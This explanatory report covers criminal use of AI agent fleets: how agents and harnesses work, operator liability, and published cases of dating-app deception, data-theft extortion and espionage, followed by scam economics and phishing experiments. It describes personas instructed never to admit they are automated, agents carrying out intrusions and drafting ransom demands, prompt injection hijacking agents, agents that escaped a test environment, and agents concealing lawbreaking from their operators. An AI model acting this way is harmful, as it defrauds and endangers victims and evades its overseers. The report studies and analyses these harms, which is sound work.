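# Criminal use of AI agent fleets: the responsibility of operators and the controls proposed

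## What is a fleet of AI agents, and who operates it?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a messaging account, a code interpreter or a payment card. It is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, the model only produces text, and the tools turn that text into actions. A fleet is many agents running at the same time for one operator. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents, sets their goals and controls their tools. The agents in a fleet may exchange messages or have no contact at all.

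Fleets have ordinary commercial uses. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of technical and operations staff and, after promising early results, has to ask whether the agents have complied with the law. Other operators have used fleets for fraud, extortion and data theft. These crimes raise the questions of when an operator is guilty of what the agents did, who compensates the victims, how investigators can trace an agent to a person, and which controls would help.

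### How an agent works

An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, surrounds the model and runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command and report the output. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request. One instruction from a person can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

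The model interacts with the outside world only through the harness, which runs on the user's own machine in the version of Codex that Bolin describes. Several parties contribute to the prompt. OpenAI's server supplies a system message, which ranks above the other instructions, and software on the customer's side supplies the tool list and the remaining instructions. Tool results also go into the prompt, including the text of web pages written by strangers.

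### From one agent to many

To use a commercial model, an operator opens an account with the company that serves it and receives an API key, a secret string that is sent with every request and identifies the account to bill. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the manual for a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers, describes how an operator can run many agents from one definition. The operator defines an agent once by choosing a model, instructions and tools. Each run of that definition is a session with its own task and history, and the operator can start as many sessions as the account's limits allow. The operator can also schedule sessions to start automatically.

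Agents can also start other agents. A single task may start several agents and sessions, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), so the size of a fleet is a poor guide to how many decisions a person made.

Accounts and operators also do not always correspond one to one. An operator may spread a fleet over many accounts or use someone else's key, as happened in a data-theft case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A provider that traces a stolen key will identify the key's owner instead of the operator.

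### How a fleet differs from a botnet or a room of scammers

Criminals controlled large numbers of machines long before language models existed. *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes criminals who infect other people's computers and organise them into a network that they manage remotely. According to *Botnets*, a guide from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), a botnet usually contains several thousand devices, and the owner of an infected phone or robot vacuum cleaner may not know it is infected.

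The operator of an AI agent fleet rents computing from a company or runs it at home, whereas a botnet uses the infected machines of thousands of unwitting owners. A fleet that runs on rented models depends on a few suppliers, who can cut it off. Each agent starts from a goal and generates its own next step, unlike a conventional bot, which carries out commands.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes malicious AI swarms from older political manipulation campaigns, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. It defines a swarm as a set of agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A fleet is a broader category because it also includes agents that do not coordinate, such as a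 thousand agents that each write to a different victim.

Schroeder and colleagues illustrate the limits of human labour with the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The figure shows that the operation's reach was narrow, but not that a shortage of staff was the reason. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what they write about swarms is projection.

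For fraud, the closer comparison is a scam centre staffed by people. UN News (2026), summarising a report by the UN human rights office, cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia. By March 2025, traffickers had brought victims from 66 countries into such centres. Each worker has a mind of their own, which matters to a court because a worker can be guilty, refuse, run away or testify against the boss.

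In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect that agents willing to break the law for their operator, which they call "AI henchmen", would be less likely than human accomplices to trade evidence for a lighter sentence, and might have memories that the operator can erase. They are writing about future agents as capable as human experts. If a fleet runs on a commercial model, erasing the agents' memories may still leave evidence, because the company serving the model may hold its own record of every call.

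### Who takes part, and what each can see

The operator is called the "user" in some legal papers and the "principal" in others. Computer scientists often call the model provider the "vendor".

The chain begins with the developer, the company that trains the model. The developer's training and safeguards largely determine which requests the model will refuse. The developer sees how the model is used only if it also runs the model for customers.

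A model provider is a company that serves a model over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and providers. Chocron and colleagues analyse an arrangement in which the provider receives the input of each model call, returns the output, and logs both with the time, session and account. In this arrangement, the provider does not see what the agent then does, or which tools and machines the operator uses. It can warn the customer, slow the traffic or close the account.

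How much a provider can see depends on the service and its arrangement with the customer. When Anthropic runs the whole agent and not only the model, the session log records every model call, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, although the customer can delete sessions. For customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement, Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not the data.

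An operator may buy access to a provider's service from a reseller, through accounts that the reseller controls. Some resellers have the provider's permission, but others, according to Anthropic, open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen keys and fake or stolen payment cards. The provider then sees the reseller's accounts, with the traffic of unrelated customers mixed together. The reseller can see its customers' exchanges, and some resellers save and sell them.

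The operator has the widest control, which covers the goals, the instructions, the tools, the loop and the machines that run it. The operator can also rewrite incoming material before the model receives it. In principle the operator can read everything the agents do, though nobody could keep up with several thousand open conversations.

The agent comes next, and sometimes there is a tasker below it, a person hired online to do one part of a job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents hiring people through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and through RentAHuman, a site built for agents to post errands. One errand posted there in February 2026 was to meet the agent's "human" at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. A tasker controls only their own part of the job and may know nothing about the rest.

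The last parties in the chain are the victim and the services where the harm occurs, such as a bank, a telephone company, a social network, or a firm whose server the agent has entered. A victim sees messages or a loss. A service sees more, such as the accounts and network addresses behind the activity, and can block an account or hold a payment. The main obstacle to tracing an agent is that neither can see the account at the model provider.

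### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a provider can see or stop depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, so every call passes through a customer account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced) and run it on their own computers, where no provider can see how it is used.

The categories overlap because companies such as Fireworks AI host open-weight models for paying customers, and those calls pass through a provider's systems like any others. Operators can use an open-weight model without a provider being able to see the calls only if they run the model themselves.

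Chocron and colleagues regard hosted models as the default even for criminals, since they offer the strongest capabilities and spare the operator the cost and engineering work of self-hosting. The argument is reasonable, but the lead in capability shrinks as downloadable models improve. An operator can also use a hosted model for one stage and a local one for another. Anthropic banned the account of a contractor who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform in Mali, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which ran on a local model.

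### Three ways a fleet comes to break the law

The operator may intend the crime. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine cybercriminals who tell an agent to extort cryptocurrency and forward it to their wallets. The agent creates dozens of fake profiles, joins an online group of investors, finds a post in which a 16-year-old shows off his gains, and blackmails him with fabricated images. The criminals intended the extortion but did not choose the victim, the method or the sum.

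An operator may also state a lawful goal too broadly. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns some weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme, with hired staff and weekly meetings. Chocron and colleagues give a more believable example, in which a company deploys an agent to stop customers from cancelling. Guilt-laden messages prove effective and escalate into harassment. Neither the user nor the company asked for wrongdoing, but each chose the goal and could have set limits on it.

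Lastly, the agents may act against the operator's wishes. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection, and so make a harmless browsing agent send out private data. In that case the outsider has criminal intent and the operator does not. Agents can also depart from their instructions without an outsider's involvement, which researchers call misalignment. The best-known instance is the OpenAI agents that left their test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

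Chocron and colleagues classify harm from both over-broad goals and hijacking as unintentional. This suits their purpose, since the operator is not trying to avoid being traced in either case. But the two need to be separated when judging guilt, because an operator who wrote a careless goal has made a choice that the operator of a hijacked agent may not have made.

Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. Someone can write a vague goal and hope the agent breaks the law to achieve it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an agent might also conceal its lawbreaking from the person it serves, which would let that person deny knowing about it. Using many agents adds further difficulties. A fault in one definition recurs in every session started from it, and Krook points out that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

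### Criminal guilt and civil claims

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. A civil claim is brought by the injured person, usually for money. The law of civil wrongs outside contract is called tort. The same act can lead to both a prosecution and a civil claim. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court generally decides which account is more likely to be true.

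Most crimes require a mental element, called *mens rea*, as well as the forbidden conduct. Depending on the offence, it may be intention, knowledge or recklessness, which broadly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Under strict liability, which exists in both criminal and civil law, a person is liable without any proof of intention or carelessness.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another committed, as when an employer is liable for an employee who injures somebody while doing the job. Some legal scholars would hold developers and operators liable for their agents in the same way. But an employer is liable only if the employee has done wrong, and existing law treats an agent as software or property, not as a person. *Superintelligence and Law* lists this among the obstacles to holding the start-up founder liable. O'Keefe and colleagues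 propose placing legal duties directly on agents, without giving them any rights, so that a court could at least find that an agent had broken one.

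## What crimes have agent fleets been used for?

Criminals have used AI agents to run fake dating profiles, to steal companies' data and demand money for keeping it private, and to spy for governments. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ban accounts that break their rules and publish some of the cases they find. They usually cannot see what the victims paid. None of the reports below comes from a trial, so the descriptions of who did what are mostly Anthropic's and OpenAI's own.

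### The dating-app network

A China-based app studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and then used Claude to write messages from invented people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human and aimed it at users in the United States. About three in four of the profiles that a user swiped through were these AI personas. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas conversed with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages.

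The personas ran without supervision. Their standing instructions from the studio were never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software in the apps invented likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

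The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, taskers whom the studio recruited by invitation. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do, and this helped convince users that the apps were genuine. They also sent messages but wrote few of them. A small model from another company generated three possible replies, and tapping one cancelled any reply that Claude was about to send. The studio paid taskers for each message, call and follow-back.

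That small model also scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings. A third model, an image editor, produced the personas' pictures. Each AI company therefore handled a part of the work that looked fairly ordinary, and the exchanges with Claude looked like those on a role-playing or companionship service.

Once users had used up their quota of matches and messages, they could buy more with coins sold in the app. The studio could therefore earn money from a long chat without asking for a bank transfer, the point at which many victims of romance fraud become suspicious. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income, and the loss per user may have been small. The harm was not only financial, since some users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress and the persona stayed in character.

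The studio had accessed Claude mostly through resellers in China, which supplied a changing set of accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the operation, including some belonging to the studio's employees. It also shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had hidden features from their reviewers. Anthropic did not report any arrests or refunds. A ban on using a model does not take away an operator's apps, customers or taskers, so the studio could have tried to connect a different model.

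A persona is a profile, not a running program, so we can't infer from the figure of 4,700 how many agents were active at any moment. Even so, this case fits the definition of a fleet better than any other published fraud case, because it involved thousands of continuous conversations on behalf of one operator. The deception was simple, and Anthropic found no new technique in it. Anthropic compares it to a 2025 case in which someone sold scammers a Telegram bot that wrote their dating messages. The studio went further by letting Claude hold the whole conversation.

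### Data theft and extortion

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic banned several groups of accounts whose holders it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. They worked separately and with their own tools, and Anthropic links them by their similar methods and aims.

One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another break-in, the attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They published the data on a website to press the company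 into paying. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Some other reported results rest on the criminals' own claims, including one that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

The operators usually gave the agents a broad aim, such as retrieving data from a list of targets. The agents then examined each system, wrote and ran programs, summarised what they found and continued until the task was complete. According to Anthropic, the operator very often may not have understood the systems the agents were working in. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and ran the business side. One French-speaking operator developed an online shop for stolen card records with Claude and gave it a web address that imitated the French national police. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000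 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had robbed and extorted.

Agents did only part of the work. The French-speaking operator gathered many of his stolen logins by running existing scanning software on ten rented computers, which does not require a language model. The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims. One of these keys was used for further attacks for roughly three weeks, through the victim's account and presumably at the victim's expense.

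A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 delegated work to agents that ran in parallel. He took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. He then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by adapting one successful method to each of them. His stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

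In the best-known extortion case, which Anthropic (2025) reported in August 2025, an attacker used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against a series of organisations. Particle.news' summary of the report, *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, gives the number as at least 17, including hospitals and other health bodies, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent searched for ways into their systems, collected passwords and stole data. It then analysed the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each. The demands ranged from roughly $75,000 to more than $500,000.

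The attacker's role is less well documented than the agent's. The attacker used the agent for extortion and stood to receive the money, but let it decide even how much to demand. The case is often cited as evidence of autonomous crime, and it shows one person doing work that would normally take a team. It is weaker evidence about fleets, because an attacker can target 17 victims one after another with a single agent.

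### Espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets around the world (Fortune, 2025), including government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. The attackers got into a small number of them (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

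The agents carried out the attacks as well as advising on them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an agent that linked the stages of an intrusion largely by itself, from finding a way in to taking data, and made many of the decisions along the way. People built the software that let the model do this, and they manipulated the model into attacking the targets. They also stepped in during each campaign, at perhaps four to six critical points according to Anthropic, for instance to approve moving from scouting a target to breaking in and to decide which data to take. Most of the targets seem to have withstood the attempt, so the campaign is better evidence that an agent could take over much of the work than that it could do the work well.

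By September 2026 Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using agent fleets, from state services to individuals. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, which included two undergraduates and was probably in Changsha, China, targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, while another thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from public websites, including American military ones. The group extracted students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The agents searched for targets worldwide, but the operators concentrated their own hands-on work on victims inside China.

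Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the change as people moving from hands-on operators to overseers. That fits most of the intrusions above but fits fraud less well, because the dating network still needed real faces and many gangs still need people to do the talking.

### A scam operation run by people

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia, probably in or around the border city of Poipet. OpenAI began its investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. The workers posed as romantic partners, investment experts, representatives of gambling sites and police officers. They spoke to their targets on services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and often moved from one story to another, such as courting someone and then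 recommending a cryptocurrency investment.

People ran these scams and used ChatGPT as an aid. It wrote and translated messages and produced images of forged passports, legal notices and a trading screen with invented figures. Managers used it to write announcements, translate between staff, and record workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. They also used it to make job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the material suggests that some of the people typing the messages were themselves trafficking victims.

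OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages also mention victims who lost thousands of dollars each, which OpenAI could not verify. The estimate is not directly comparable to the 25,000 people reached by the dating network, because Anthropic counted people who exchanged messages with its model, while OpenAI inferred a number from scattered references. A few hundred victims of investment fraud can also lose more money than many thousands of people who buy coins in an app.

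There is little sign that agents have replaced trafficked workers in scam centres. By late 2025 traffickers had brought people of nearly 80 nationalities into the centres, up from 66 early that year, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), and new centres had appeared in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa. The centres spread as language models became cheap and widely available.

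### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. These cases can show that a crime is possible, but not how common it is. The report also leaves out crimes committed with open-weight models that criminals run on their own computers.

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, examined a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account holder had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer attack methods, which produced 13,873 matches. They also scored each holder's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

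The share of account holders with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to a shift in requests for help, away from building malware and toward working inside networks the attackers had already entered.

Because the score is a sum, a person who builds working malware and never uses it can still score highly, and Guru and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample, because Anthropic banned others in the same period and the study kept only those with enough detail for the matching. If investigators wrote fuller notes as the year went on, scores could have risen without any change in the crimes. The study is reasonable evidence that the cases reaching Anthropic's investigators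 became more serious, but it cannot establish how quickly cybercrime with AI is growing. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is increasing.

Eighty percent of the account holders used Claude Code, so most already had access to an agent, but they mainly used it to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine percent wanted help developing attack tools, while only 54 people, or 6.5%, used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had higher average risk scores than the rest.

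The study does not count fleets, so a criminal who runs one agent would look the same in its data as one who runs a hundred, if they used the same methods. MITRE ATT&CK also has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack without human help. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 of the catalogued methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk account holders. The software it had built around the model set it apart.

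### What official fraud figures record

Police statistics cover far more victims than the AI companies' reports, but they contain much less information about the technology. The main American source is the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. It marks 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

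The FBI applies the AI label, for tracking purposes only, to crimes in which somebody used AI as a tool. The label covers cloned voices on the telephone, fabricated videos of celebrities and dating profiles with generated scripts, none of which requires an agent. The report mentions scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, which is close to what a fleet does, but it does not count them separately.

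Whether a crime is labelled as AI-related also depends on what the victim noticed. A user of the Chinese studio's apps who believed the personas were human would have had no reason to mention AI. Complaints with a reported AI link account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap does not prove it, since many of those cases may have involved no AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Victims can also wrongly suspect that they were dealing with a machine.

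The table below compares complaints that carry the AI label with all complaints of the same type. The averages come from dividing the FBI totals.

| Type of crime | All losses | Losses with AI label | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | $123,000 | $224,100 |
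| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | $20,700 | $39,900 |

The complaint figures don't consistently show that AI increases the loss per victim, and don't rule out that it increases the number of victims. The average loss across all AI-labelled complaints is almost twice the general average, but much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud involves large sums and makes up 71% of the AI-labelled losses. Within investment fraud the gap is only about 22%, and in romance fraud AI-labelled complaints involve smaller losses than the others. The high average for business email compromise is based on only 135 complaints.

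The FBI's AI figures also don't show a trend. The report's three-year comparison for victims aged 60 and over has no AI figures for 2023 and 2024 because the FBI did not record the AI label in those years. Total losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but the rise began before criminals had capable language models and has many possible causes.

European and international figures are even less specific. INTERPOL cites British statistics in which fraud makes up 43% of all estimated crime, and a City of London Police assessment that puts losses at about $3.5 billion, up 33% in a year. Neither figure separates frauds that used AI from those that did not. INTERPOL's own count of fraud-related alerts between police forces rose by 54% from 2024 to 2025, which partly reflects how actively police cooperated.

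### Estimates from companies that sell fraud prevention

The INTERPOL assessment also makes two stronger claims about AI. One is that agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud schemes without human help. The only example it cites is Anthropic's report of August 2025. The assessment describes ransom sums calculated from the victim's finances and alarming ransom notes, which closely matches the extortion of the 17 organisations. The general claim about fraud therefore rests on a single case of data theft and extortion, reported by one company. When INTERPOL (2026) announced the assessment to the press, it listed the claim among the key findings without citing the source.

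INTERPOL also says that fraud with AI is 4.5 times as profitable as fraud without it. The figure comes from a report on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, but INTERPOL applies it to financial fraud in general. Even for cryptocurrency scams, comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't would not show that AI caused the difference in profit. Large, well-organised gangs probably earn more per scam and are also more likely to buy new tools.

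For worldwide scam losses, INTERPOL relies on an estimate of $442 billion for 2025 from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, and Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and so benefits when the total is high. The estimate is based on a survey of adults about their encounters with scams. A few very large losses can distort such estimates when researchers scale them up to whole populations, and respondents differ on what counts as a scam. These weaknesses don't make the estimate false, and a survey can find losses that official counts miss, since many victims never go to the police. But surveys of victims are poorly suited to measuring the use of agents, because a person who received a month of affectionate messages usually cannot tell whether they came from an unattended agent or from a worker in Poipet using ChatGPT.

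## How does replacing human labour change fraud?

A scammer bears the expense of a conversation whether or not the target pays, and when a person does the talking, most of that expense is the person's time. Using an agent instead reduces it to the price of the model calls. This changes which targets are worth approaching and where the scammer still needs staff.

### The break-even point

A contact is worth making when the expected income exceeds the cost:

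chance of success × average take > cost of the contact

A scam breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of one conversation divided by the take, which is what the operator keeps from a successful scam after paying anyone who helps to move the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the take is $500 and a conversation held by a person costs $5. The scam then needs one payer in every 100 people, or 1%, to break even. If an agent can hold the same conversation for $0.05, one payer in 10,000 is enough, or 0.01%.

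Cheaper conversations make it profitable to approach groups in which almost nobody would pay, but they do not make anybody more likely to pay. The success rate could also fall over time if many fleets approached the same people and they became warier.

### Why scammers put most people off

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied how a scammer should choose targets when each conversation is expensive. He calls people viable if they would pay if pursued. If a viable person yields a net gain G and each attempt costs C, pursuing everybody is profitable only when the viable share of the population exceeds C/(G + C). This is the break-even rate again, because G + C equals the take. If 1% of people are viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

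When pursuing everybody would lose money, the scammer has to select. Signs such as a person's job or manner of replying help to predict who will pay, but they are unreliable. A strict scammer misses people who would have paid, while a lenient one wastes effort on people who won't. Relaxing the standard a little adds some share of the viable people and some share of the others, and it raises profit only as long as

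(added share of viable people) ÷ (added share of the others) > (1 − d)/d × C/G

The right-hand side grows as viable people become rarer, so the scammer has to be stricter about whom he pursues. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people are viable, the scammer should pursue 82% of the viable people, but if only 1% are viable, he should pursue 34% of them. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

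This may explain why scammers send absurd emails about West African millions. Sending them costs almost nothing, but somebody has to correspond with everyone who replies. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although many people associate such stories with fraud. Herley argues that the story filters out sceptical people and leaves the scammer with the few who are likely to pay. A more plausible email would attract more victims, but also many people who would drop out after a long correspondence. He supports this with his model and the count of emails, not with data on real scammers' earnings, so he explains why the practice would be rational but doesn't establish that scammers chose it for that reason.

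The table applies Herley's formula to the invented prices above. It assumes a million people, of whom 1,000 would pay $500. It also assumes that a scammer comparing someone who would pay with someone who wouldn't picks the right one nine times out of ten, as in one of Herley's examples.

| | $5 conversation | $0.05 conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people worth pursuing | 36% | 99% |
| Other people worth pursuing | 1.5% | 64% |
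| Profit with the best filter | $103,000 | $460,000 |
| Profit from pursuing everybody | loss of $4.5 million | $450,000 |

When a conversation costs $5, the scam makes money only if an absurd opening story filters out people who would not pay. At five cents, the filter adds only about 2% to the profit, so the scammer has little reason to use it and can open with a believable story instead. The number of people who get drawn into a conversation and never pay then rises from about 15,000 to about 642,000. They lose no money, but some will have confided in a persona, as users of the Chinese studio's dating apps did.

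Cheap conversation also lets small operators survive a run of failures. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, so a scammer with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. The same 500 attempts would cost $25 at five cents each.

Replacing human labour also weakens a defence Herley suggested, which is to flood scammers with plausible targets who never pay, as volunteers called scam-baiters do for fun. A wasted conversation hardly matters to a scammer who pays five cents for it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest between agents on both sides. The scammers' agents try to screen out baiters, while the defenders' agents try to pass as victims and collect useful intelligence. Baiting can still hurt the scammer if the conversation reaches a human employee or uses up an account that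 was hard to obtain.

### How many workers the dating network replaced

In the dating-app case, Claude handled an average of roughly 169,000 messages a day. Assuming one worker could send 600 messages a day, or one every 72 seconds throughout a 12-hour shift, the studio would have needed about 280 workers each day. At 300 messages per worker, it would have needed twice as many. If the total includes messages from the users, both estimates fall by about half.

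A workforce of that size is realistic for a scam company. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance scams that lead to fake investments, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking. They mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) found targets and won their trust, largely by following scripts. The other 13% managed the division, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

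But agents are not always cheaper than people. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported that agents had fully taken over the work of building trust. The hundredfold saving in the invented example therefore doesn't apply to a gang that pays its workers almost nothing. Such a gang may still want agents because they don't need guards, dormitories or a compound that police can raid. Agents make a larger difference to a would-be scammer who has no compound.

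### Experiments with people

The break-even model also depends on whether agents persuade people as well as human scammers do. Gressel and colleagues tested this in a week-long experiment on WhatsApp. They told volunteers they would chat with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The agent's software added typing delays and small errors, kept summaries of earlier days' chats, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

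Of the 32 volunteers who started the main study, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the agent than in the person and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the seventh day, the agent and the person each asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent (about ten people) did so for the agent, and 18% (about four) did so for the person.

The result is good evidence that an agent can pass as a person for a week, even with people who write to it every day, but weaker evidence that agents outperform criminals. The human partners had no experience of running scams, and the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing an app is also much easier to agree to than sending savings to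 a stranger.

Experiments on phishing, in which a message tries to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password, have measured clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Twelve percent of the control group clicked, compared with 54% of those who received personalised emails from human experts, 54% of those who received fully automated ones and 56% of those who received emails from a language model with human help. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the experts and the model, but it does show that automation kept most of the benefit of personalisation. The paper estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, based on an economic model rather than observed thefts.

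*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, describes a much larger field experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers used email addresses to search for personal information about 7,700 people and had a model write each of them a personalized phishing email. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, puts the click rate at between 2.4 and three times that of generic phishing. According to Phishing Tackle, a security vendor, each message cost roughly three US cents. Scammers used to reserve this kind of research for valuable targets such as finance directors, but at that price they can do it for anybody with an email address.

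More personal detail does not always help, however. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each level, the odds that a participant would open the link rose by 28%, but the average convincingness rating rose by only 2.4 points out of 100. Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious. Those who would not click became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it, which would leave a company's security staff with fewer warnings. The participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers can't predict how many would click at work.

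Older people are a frequent target of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers and succeeded with 11%, or about twelve of them. That rate would be far above break-even in the invented example, even with human labour, but the study counted compromised volunteers, not $500 payments.

Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance at distinguishing AI-generated scam calls from recordings of people, even though many felt confident. They took hesitations and breathing as signs of a human and often judged flawless human recordings to be artificial. They listened to recordings under controlled conditions, so the study did not test whether an agent could keep a suspicious person on the line.

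### Whether models agree to run a scam

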